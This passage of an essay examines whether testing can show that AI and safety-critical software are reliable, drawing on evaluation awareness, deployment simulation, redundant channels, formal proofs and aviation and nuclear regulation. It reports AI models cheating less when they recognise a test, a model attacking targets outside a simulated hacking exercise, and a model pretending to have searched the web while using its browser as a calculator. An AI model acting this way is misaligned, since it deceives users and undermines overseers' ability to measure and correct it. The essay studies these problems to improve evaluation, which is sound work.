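If the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them, the measured failure rate is half the true rate, an error testers could tolerate. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, the measured rate is a hundredth of the true rate. But if the model fails just as often when it recognises a test as when it doesn't (m₀ = m), recognition doesn't affect the measured rate.

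Researchers have published little about the gap between m and m₀. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 per cent of runs instead of 34 per cent. The previous version's rate hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a roughly fivefold drop is large enough to take seriously.

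Anthropic has looked for such effects inside a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audits, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without a good estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audits' results upwards or downwards, or by how much.

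A model that recognizes a test can also seem more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises that appeared to give it internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its reasoning often mentioned that the surroundings might be simulated. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, the exercise exaggerates the danger, but the institute could not yet say whether this was true. It also noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their task.

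### When the test becomes a target

A score can also rise because developers target it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in 1975 with the statistics governments used to steer monetary policy. "Goodhart's law" now refers to the general tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target.

This can happen without cheating. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a program, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and tests them all on the same 400 published cases. Chance alone typically moves each score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 93 per cent on average. The developer releases that version and reports its score, though the version is no more accurate than the other 19. Next year's developers will have to beat that score, and can do so by training more versions.

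A system can also exploit a test's scoring rules. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, awards points for each useful thing an answer contains, so longer answers have more chances to score. OpenAI therefore deducts points for length. Before the deduction, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-6 Astra 56.9, but GPT-5.5's answers were about 30 per cent longer. After it, GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 and Astra 58.3. Which model ranks higher thus depends on a deduction of about three points per 500 characters, which users never see.

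The test cases may also have been in the model's training data. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Because Astra might already have learned about those flaws, OpenAI built another version using flaws from the previous three months, and Astra again did substantially better than before. This result supports the claim that the ability was real, but the newer flaws can serve as a fresh test only once, because they too could soon appear in training data.

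### Replaying real conversations

In July 2026 OpenAI published a method that addresses several of these problems together. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
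3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use another model to count each known kind, such as harassment or deceiving the user about tools, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, count again in the same way in real conversations, and compare.

The rates are direct estimates of what users will encounter because the company did not choose the conversations for their difficulty. No one had to think of the situations in advance, either. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply best to the remaining traffic.

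Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with an older kind of test, which uses prompts that had made previous models misbehave. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the older tests did so in seven. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism. The older tests for extremism had recorded no failures by any of the models, so they could not predict a change.

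Forecasting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the simulation predicted 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 63.4. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The table shows how often the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer than each alternative. One alternative assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

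| Change in the real rate | Closer than the older tests | Closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Smaller | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Overall, the simulation was not significantly better than assuming no change. It did better where rates had changed considerably, but that comparison is biased in its favour, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong in those cases, and nobody knows beforehand which they will be. The simulation's advantage over the older tests is also modest. OpenAI registered its first forecasts before the release, and they were not significantly better than the older tests. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The simulation did better in the final comparison, but that comparison includes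 corrections the team made after seeing the results, and Williams and colleagues caution against treating it as confirmation.

The method did much more to reduce evaluation awareness. When another copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts were tests, it identified at least 98.9 per cent of those from each group of traditional tests and mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. The main clues were crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In traditional tests of misbehaviour, the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. For the simulated conversations, every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real conversations.

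### Calculator hacking

One misbehaviour shows what the simulation can find and how badly wrong its numbers can be. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". No existing test looked for it. When Williams and colleagues later ran their search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, they found the behaviour, so the method would have exposed it before release. This is a success, but it is only one case, and the misbehaviour was fairly common.

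For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and the real environment. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error for any misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects that the main cause was a fault in its sampling process, which it has since fixed.

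Agents that use tools are hard to test for a more basic reason. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and what it does next depends on the results. Testers can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might do the damage they want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent the results, and tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A judge that saw one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a record of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

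Later results were worse. OpenAI used the method on 54,218 coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the judge picked the simulated version 42.6 per cent of the time. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the more than tenfold gap between it and Astra suggests that simulations have to become more realistic as models improve.

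Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these tasks, 53 per cent fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, the reduction was 57 per cent. This is good evidence that the improvement did not come from awareness of testing that was visible in the models' reasoning, but it doesn't rule out an effect from awareness they never put into words.

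Neither model received a flag in the most serious category, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, 54,218 tasks without such a flag put the rate below about one in 18,000, if the tasks are representative and the monitor detects every case. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The methods for estimating very small probabilities could help, but only if old conversations contain situations that provoke the failure. Conversations with a model that could only write text, for example, do not include requests to move users' money.

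### What representative tests can still show

Replayed conversations include the attacks that people tried on the previous model, in the proportions they occurred, but can't include attacks that people will invent after studying the new one. A representative test still measures how often honest users will run into trouble, which for the hotel lock is once in a billion mistyped codes. For attackers, testers can report only how much effort they spent searching and what they found. If a skilled team spends a month attacking a lock without opening it, a hotel has some reason to trust the lock against a burglar who has only an afternoon, but little reason to trust it against a gang that could work on it for a year.

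If the system might recognise tests, testers can measure how recognisable they are. Suppose the best possible detector, given equal numbers of real and test cases, classifies a share A of them correctly. As long as the system's behaviour depends only on what it receives, its failure rates in testing and in use can differ by at most

2A − 1.

A detector that is right 55 per cent of the time thus allows a difference of up to ten percentage points between the failure rates in testing and in use. That may be acceptable for a program that makes small mistakes in a fifth of its replies. It is useless for a system that must fail less than once in a million uses, because the test could show no failures while the system failed in one use in ten. Testers also can't be sure they have found the best possible detector, and the system may be better at telling tests from real use than any detector they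 have tried.

Comparisons between versions can be reliable even when this uncertainty makes absolute rates unreliable. If two models recognise the tests equally often and react to them in the same way, the tests will understate both failure rates by the same factor and still rank the models correctly. Testers have to check that assumption for each new model, since Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reacted very differently to the same sentence.

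The surest way to keep a test from being recognised is to measure real use. Restaurant critics book under false names for this reason, and since 2017 European regulators have required new types of car to pass emissions tests on the road. A developer can do the same by checking a random sample of a model's work after release, as long as nothing reveals which tasks are in the sample. But mistakes in these tasks can do real harm, such as permanently deleting a customer's files.

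## Can knowing how a system works replace the missing tests?

Checking a model's work after release reveals some failures only once they have done harm. Evidence from a system's design, such as a proof or a simple mechanism, can sometimes rule out a failure before anyone relies on the system, even in untested cases.

### The multiplier with no method

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but its next answer could still be wrong, because nothing connects one entry in the table with another. A pocket calculator would pass the same tests, but we can trust it with other numbers because it follows a known method that works for any two numbers. The tests only have to confirm that it follows the method correctly.

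Checking a method can take far less work than checking each of its answers. Long multiplication, for example, uses the 100 products of single digits and a few rules for carrying and adding, so someone who has checked these knows that the method gives the right answer for numbers of any length. A table covering all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would have 10^20 entries, and each would need its own check.

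If testers choose 3,000 pairs at random and the program answers them all correctly, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one entry in 1,000 is wrong, wherever the table came from. Worden therefore goes too far in saying that such tests show only that the program works for the tested pairs. But they cannot show that every entry is right, and any wrong entries could all be in the part of the table that a particular user needs.

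Worden makes the same argument about neural networks. A full description of a large network would list billions of connection weights, and the only way to predict an output from that list is to run the network. He concludes that a network that passes a test "has only passed that test case, and nothing more", and that nobody can confidently extrapolate from its test results to how it will behave in use.

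Learned systems can generalise beyond the cases they were trained on. The weather model FourCastNet forecast that storms in the western Pacific would intensify, even though its training data included strong storms only in other oceans. A table of past weather could not have done this. Waymo's cars never meet exactly the same traffic twice, yet they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Computational reliabilists would point out that people can measure this kind of generalisation without examining a model's weights.

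The storm experiment also supports a weaker version of Worden's claim. When FourCastNet was trained without any strong tropical storms, it could not forecast them, though it was as accurate as before on ordinary weather. Tests can show how well a network generalises to situations like the tested ones, but not where it stops generalising. People who know a system's method can often work out its limits in advance. For example, anyone who knows that a calculator stores ten digits can tell which sums it will round.

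Worden accepts that a driverless taxi is safe if it drives more safely than people do and nobody can sabotage it, and that a network which diagnoses better than doctors may be worth using. But he thinks any safety argument must rest on the whole system, including any controls around the network.

### Evidence for the properties that matter

Design evidence doesn't have to cover everything a system does. Daniel Jackson's *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* recommends that developers identify a few critical properties and produce direct evidence for each. For example, a radiotherapy machine must never give a patient an overdose, though it may sometimes be out of service. Similarly, an online shop can lose the occasional shopping basket as long as it always charges the right amount.

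Developers can then design the system to make those properties easier to establish. Suppose a radiotherapy program has 100,000 lines, but only one 200-line module can switch on the beam, and that module checks the total dose first. To rule out an overdose, reviewers can concentrate on those 200 lines and on whatever prevents the rest of the program from switching on the beam. If any part of the program could switch it on, they would have to examine all 100,000 lines.

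Jackson calls the resulting argument a dependability case. An outsider should be able to check it with much less effort than it took to build, and it should state every assumption that the developers have not justified. He contrasts this with showing that the developers followed good practices, which is indirect evidence of dependability. In 2009 he found no compelling evidence that using any particular practice was enough to establish a program's quality.

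Testing still matters after reviewers have read the code. A thousand varied treatments without an overdose would be weak evidence that a program is safe if nobody had read it. But if reviewers already have good reason to think the 200 lines are correct, the same tests check whether they missed something.

### How design evidence and tests combine

Bayes' theorem shows how much each kind of evidence contributes. A failure count alone cannot distinguish a system with no faults from one with very rare faults. But suppose that inspection has given engineers a reason to think that a system has no faults with probability θ, and that a faulty version would fail with probability p on each use. After n clean tests,

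P(no faults) = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n).

For example, engineers who have checked a lift's control program might think there is a 50 per cent chance that it has no faults. If a faulty version would fail on one trip in 1,000, then 3,000 clean trips raise that chance to 95 per cent. If a faulty version would fail on only one trip in a million, the same 3,000 trips raise it only to 50.1 per cent. Clean tests are informative only if a faulty system would probably have failed them. For Worden's table, θ might be extremely small, so even a long run of correct answers might not make it likely that every entry is right.

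Engineers rarely know p, but they can assume the worst possible value. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe one such method, conservative Bayesian inference, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They say that someone who is 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, and then sees it run for n hours without failing, can expect it to run for another 10n hours without failing.

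If a system has run for a year without failing, an observer who started with no opinion should give it only about a 9 per cent chance of lasting another ten. If the observer started 95 per cent confident that the system had no faults, the chance is at least 96 per cent, whatever the failure rate of a faulty version. Most of that confidence comes from the prior, because the chance would be at least 95 per cent even without the year of testing. The testing helps more with the near future, cutting the maximum chance of failure over the next year from 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

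Bloomfield and Rushby use this result to plan a gradual release. Few copies of a new aircraft fly in the first year, so its makers might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of operation. That would take 10,000 hours of testing, or about six weeks on ten machines, whereas Butler and Finelli's target would take more than a million years on one. Each year's experience then supports the next year's larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early passengers face a greater risk than later ones, as long as the risk is low enough every year. The plan assumes that neither the software nor the conditions of use change in ways that matter.

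This all depends on whether the engineers' 95 per cent confidence is justified. Rushby (2013) points out in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* that checking software that is already correct gives people more reason to believe it is correct, without making it any more correct. Deciding how confident to be on the basis of those checks takes judgement. If the engineers should have been only 50 per cent confident, the guaranteed minimum chance of lasting another ten years drops from 96 to about 60 per cent.

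### A complex channel and a simple one

Engineers can make better use of the possibility that a system has no faults by adding a second, much simpler system. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of software. A simpler backup has no software, and either system can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analyse arrangements like this in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They call each system a channel, and a channel is perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates.

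Suppose the complex channel, A, fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) = 10^(−4) × 10^(−3) = 10^(−7).

The proof has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, it always shuts down the reactor when necessary. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
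3. B is either perfect or imperfect as a whole, and this does not vary from one demand to the next. So even if A failed because this demand was unusually difficult, that doesn't change the chance that B is imperfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The third step would not work if we knew only that B fails on one demand in 1,000, because the demands that make A fail might also be difficult for B. In the worst case, B would fail whenever A did, and the system would still fail on one demand in 10,000.

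Evidence for these two figures is much easier to get than direct evidence about the whole system. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a failure rate of 10^(−4) for A with 95 per cent confidence, but about 30 million to support 10^(−7) for the system. The figure for B comes mainly from proofs and inspection. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a thoroughly checked channel, though they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

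The result also averages over what the engineers don't know. There is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the system will never fail in this way, and a one in 1,000 chance that it is no better than A alone. If 50 reactors used the same design for B, a fault in that design would weaken all 50.

### Twenty-seven programs

Ordinary programs written by different teams tend to fail on the same inputs, so multiplying their failure probabilities would be wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known example. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main run of a million cases.

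The 200 tests were a good guide to each program's accuracy. By the rule of three, they put the failure rate below about 1.5 per cent, and even the worst program failed in just under 1 per cent of the million cases. Six programs never failed. But two or more programs failed in 1,255 of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one program from California failed on all of those inputs too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

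Some students had made the same mistakes, which did not come from the specification. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. If the same model writes every version, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

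### Faults that affect both channels

A two-channel system can also have shared faults, such as a misunderstood requirement or a broken sensor that both channels use. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a fault, and cautiously assume that it would make both channels fail. The bound becomes approximately

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

They suggest 10^(−5) as a plausible and cautious value for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends. With this value, the total in the example above is 10^(−5) + 10^(−7), or about one in 99,000. Shared faults account for 99 per cent of that total, so making B ten times less likely to be imperfect would hardly change it.

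An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a problem of this kind. Two engines stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers shared control of the fuel pumps, and the healthier one was supposed to take charge, but the system selected one that could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of what made a fuel computer healthy.

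The A340's designers may have suppressed the alarm to avoid false warnings, which are a drawback of any backup. For example, if either of two channels can shut down a reactor, either can also do so needlessly.

### Guarding a component that nobody understands

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar arrangement for AI. They doubt that anyone can currently understand a learned component well enough to show that it has almost no faults, so they would trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers do understand. For instance, a warehouse might use a neural network as the complex channel to steer a robot, and a switch as the simple channel to cut the robot's power whenever someone opens the gate to its enclosure. The robot then won't hit anyone who comes through the gate, however badly the network steers.

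This is the most practical answer to Worden's problem, but it works only if a simple device can recognise danger. Unlike the gate switch, a guard that makes a car brake for pedestrians has to identify people, and the only good way to do that from camera images is with another learned system. Nobody can plausibly claim that such a guard is perfect, so it may fail in the same situations as the driving system, just as the students' programs failed together, and both might miss the same cyclist in fog.

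For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of defence, components that work in different ways, and narrower conditions of use. They accept that engineers will also have to make the learned parts more trustworthy. For a chatbot, the danger is even harder to specify. A simple program can stop it from sending e-mail but can't tell whether its advice to a grieving widow is cruel.

### What a proof covers

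Formal verification can provide the strongest design evidence. A computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Testing can show this only for very small programs. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the program, and the program may differ from the model.

Binary search is a simple example. To find a name in an alphabetical list, the program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats. The computer scientist Jon Bentley published a version in the 1980s with a proof that it was correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written a similar version for the programming language Java, explained that both had the same fault, which had been in Java for about nine years. Both programs found the middle of a stretch of the list by adding the positions of its two ends and dividing by two. In a list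 of more than about a billion entries, that sum can exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in the space provided, and become negative. The proof did not cover this case because it was about ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit.

Computer-checked proofs can take such limits into account, and they have held up well under hard testing. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah reported using randomly generated test cases to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers, which translate code into processor instructions. One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which its developers had formally verified. The researchers found errors in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover, and others that arose because its description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. They then spent about six years of processor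 time testing a newer version and found no incorrect translations. In the other compilers, they had found many errors in the stages that CompCert's developers had verified.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the code that connected the verified parts to everything else. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate their work. So a proof can nearly eliminate faults in the part it covers, and testers should concentrate on the rest.

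A specification can also be wrong. Jackson describes an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its software was supposed to stop the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, and its designers had assumed that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it is on the ground. The plane slid on a film of water, so its wheels did not turn. The software blocked reverse thrust, and the plane overran the runway. A proof that the software met its specification would still have been valid, because the mistake was in the specification.

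Rushby said in 2013 that every aircraft incident caused by software came from flawed requirements, not from mistakes in turning them into code. He warned that this might not hold in other fields. In aviation, at least, better proofs about the code would not have removed the main source of danger.

### When the argument is wrong

An argument for a very low failure rate may itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that a catastrophe would then have a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total probability is

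0.999 × 10^(−9) + 10^(−3) × 10^(−3) ≈ 10^(−6).

This is about 1,000 times the report's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change it.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where an arithmetic mistake can kill, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong. A computer-checked proof avoids most mistakes of this kind, but not mistakes in the model or the specification.

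Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty can raise an estimate of one in a billion much more than it can lower it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. They add that a second argument helps even though it might be flawed too. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million. But two proofs that start from the same specification are not independent, because a mistake in the specification undermines both.

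Tests help because they can put an upper bound on how often a system would fail even if the argument for it is wrong. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a flight-control program's proof is flawed, and tests show that even then the program would fail at most once in 10,000 hours. The probability of failure in any hour is then at most about 10^(−7). This bound is far lower than tests alone could establish, but still 100 times the aviation target of 10^(−9). To meet the target, the engineers would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to one in 100,000, a figure that is hard to justify given how often experts make mistakes.

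The tests must also be able to expose the flaw. At Warsaw, testers who took their expected results from the specification would have passed the software when it blocked reverse thrust on a plane whose wheels were not turning. To find the flaw, someone would have had to ask what should happen on a flooded runway.

### Looking inside neural networks

Interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks produce their results, which would provide some of the design evidence that Worden thinks is impossible. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that such evidence can reveal differences that accuracy tests miss. Suppose two networks read X-rays identically, except that one also reacts to a small mark that appears in none of the test images. They will get the same score on any measure based on those tests,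 but the one that reacts to the mark could fail badly once the mark starts to appear. Inspecting its weights could reveal the difference. The proof shows that such pairs can exist, not that they are common. However, anyone who secretly plants a trigger in a network creates this situation.

For years, leading researchers hoped to work out the mechanisms of large networks in full, which would have given people something closer to the calculator's known method. Two of the best-known teams have since changed their priorities. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their group at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved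 difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months.

This is partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Researchers are having more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into ordinary language, such as those in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

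These tools provide a different kind of evidence from a proof or a known method. They can help investigators find out why a model misbehaved, and catch misbehaviour that its written reasoning does not mention. But developers have to test the tools too, and nobody can plausibly claim that a monitor built on them is perfect. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 10,000, and its monitor misses one in ten cases of misbehaviour in tests. If the monitor did equally well in use, it would miss misbehaviour in one task in 100,000. But if the misbehaviour in use is mostly of a kind the monitor cannot detect, the figure could be close to the original one in 10,000.

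## What evidence do regulators and operators accept?

Regulators must decide without a perfect monitor or a complete proof whether a system may go into service. Some accept a record of correct results as much of the evidence, while others give it almost no weight.

### Aircraft software

In civil aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on how much harm a failure could do. A catastrophic failure is one that could prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Under American guidance, no such failure should occur in the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby gives this as the origin of the target of 10^(−9) per hour.

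For software, manufacturers follow DO-178B or its successor DO-178C, industry guidelines for developing and checking aircraft software, and regulators do not ask them to measure that rate. The committee behind DO-178B considered ways of estimating the failure rate of finished software but concluded, in a passage Littlewood quotes, that none gave enough confidence at the levels required. The guideline therefore lists objectives to meet, with more objectives for software whose failure would be more severe.

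| Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10^(−9) | 66 |
| Severe major | 10^(−7) | 65 |
| Major | 10^(−5) | 57 |
| Minor | 10^(−3) | 28 |

Typical objectives are to document the requirements, trace each one to the code, and show that the tests cover the code. These tests check whether small parts of the program do what they should. They are not a random sample of flying conditions, so they cannot yield a failure rate.

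Rushby calls the link between the last two columns a conundrum. The target for catastrophic failures is 100 times stricter than the next target down, but the guideline adds only one objective and more independent checking. Littlewood, like Jackson, finds no evidence that good practice is enough. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) says nobody had shown that following a development-process model reliably correlates with product quality. The best result he knew of was 0.04 faults per thousand lines in a program of 100,000 lines, or about four faults in total. He thought more highly of mathematical methods, which eliminate whole classes of error, but said they could not support claims of extremely low failure rates either.

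Regulators and operators often rely on expert judgement when other evidence is insufficient. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini (1996) considers an engineer who says, from experience, that a product will fail less than once in a billion hours. To justify trust in that claim, the engineer would need to have seen several similar products achieve that rate, and hardly anyone can have done so. Strigini finds it more reasonable to trust an expert who predicts that a system will fall short, since experts are more likely to have seen that happen.

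Aircraft software has a much better service record than these doubts might suggest. In 2013 Rushby knew of no crash caused by software, and he judged that aircraft had flown enough hours to support a failure rate below 10^(−7) per hour, or even 10^(−8). By the rule of three, supporting 10^(−8) takes 300 million hours without a failure. That rate is ten times the target, and the evidence for it was available only after passengers had flown those hours.

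The record also doesn't show which precautions worked. Rushby offers two explanations and does not know which is right. The first is that the required checks may have left almost no critical faults. The second is that the true failure rate may be nearer 10^(−7) per hour, since there had been several incidents, and that the safety record may be partly due to extensive testing of complete aircraft, which manufacturers don't count as evidence about the software. If that testing ensures that even a faulty program fails less than once in 1,000 hours, the checks need only keep the chance of a faulty program below one in 10,000 to achieve that rate.

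A good safety record for earlier aircraft is also weak evidence that a new design is safe. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software worked as its designers had specified. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended activation of the software as "major", two rows below catastrophic in the table. The severity rating determines how much evidence a manufacturer has to produce, so an error in the rating can weaken the rest of the safety assessment.

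### Sizewell B

At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, assessors could rely more on testing because the protection software only has to shut down the reactor when something goes wrong. Aircraft software has to do more, because an aircraft can't be shut down in flight.

The original target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Before licensing, the assessors had evidence from the development process, intensive testing, and an analysis of the code with the MALPAS tools, the largest such analysis anyone had attempted. But the tools could not analyse some of the more complex code, and the tests did not represent the demands that the reactor would make. Littlewood reports a consensus that the evidence supported a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands rather than 10,000. The assessors then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that this weaker limit was enough. Engineers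 ran the 46,000-demand test only after the plant had its licence.

The plant had a simpler, hard-wired backup to make up for the less demanding target set for the software. If the reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, software that fails on one demand in 1,000 will fail to act about once in 1,000 years, or about 10^(−7) times per hour. If there is a one in 100 chance that the backup has a fault, the two-channel result gives a combined failure rate of about 10^(−9) per hour. Faults that affect both systems, at the cautious value of 10^(−5) per demand, would roughly double that rate. The plant thus comes close to the aviation target without anyone having to show that any single component is that reliable.

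Rushby thinks that nuclear assessors could also save on testing. By relying on tests alone, they in effect assume that the software certainly has faults. But

P(software fails) = P(it has a fault) × P(it fails, if it has a fault).

Rushby finds it very plausible that inspection could justify even a 90 per cent chance that the software has no critical faults. If it did, 3,000 tests without a failure could support the same claim as 30,000. The smaller number of tests is justified only if the 90 per cent figure is, and that figure is again a matter of expert judgement.

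### Software that has worked elsewhere

Companies that want to reuse existing software sometimes hope its record will be enough evidence. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a client who wants to run a safety function on an existing operating system. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, this function must fail less than once per ten million hours. The client has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure, and the rule of three requires only 30 million.

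Engineers call such software "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the calculation is valid only if the conditions for the rule of three hold, which is hard to establish from old logs. The logs must include every failure, even those that another fault masked. Each run must start from a known state, so that earlier runs cannot affect it, and nothing in its environment may affect the software unnoticed.

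Unrecorded failures weaken the claim. Someone who restarts a frozen machine seldom files a report. If users record only a share r of the failures, then n hours with no recorded failure support a failure rate of about 3/(rn), not 3/n. If users report one failure in 100, the client's logs support a rate of only 3 × 10^(−6) per hour, which is 30 times the limit.

A changed environment can do as much damage. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. Suppliers usually leave this mode out of their records as irrelevant. If the new application occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail each time, even though its inputs otherwise match the old ones exactly. In another case, developers had deliberately avoided using GPS signals and assured assessors that their software did not depend on them.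 When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Running the software in places with a good signal would not have revealed this problem, however many hours it ran.

Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the old and new inputs must be identical, "not merely similar". This is stricter than mathematically necessary. If at most a fraction d of inputs differ between the two uses, the failure rate per input can be at most d higher in the new use. A difference of one input in 10,000 hardly matters if one failure in 100 is tolerable, but it is too large to support a claim of one failure in ten million. Their rule is therefore right for the critical systems they have in mind, but too strict for less critical ones such as ticket machines.

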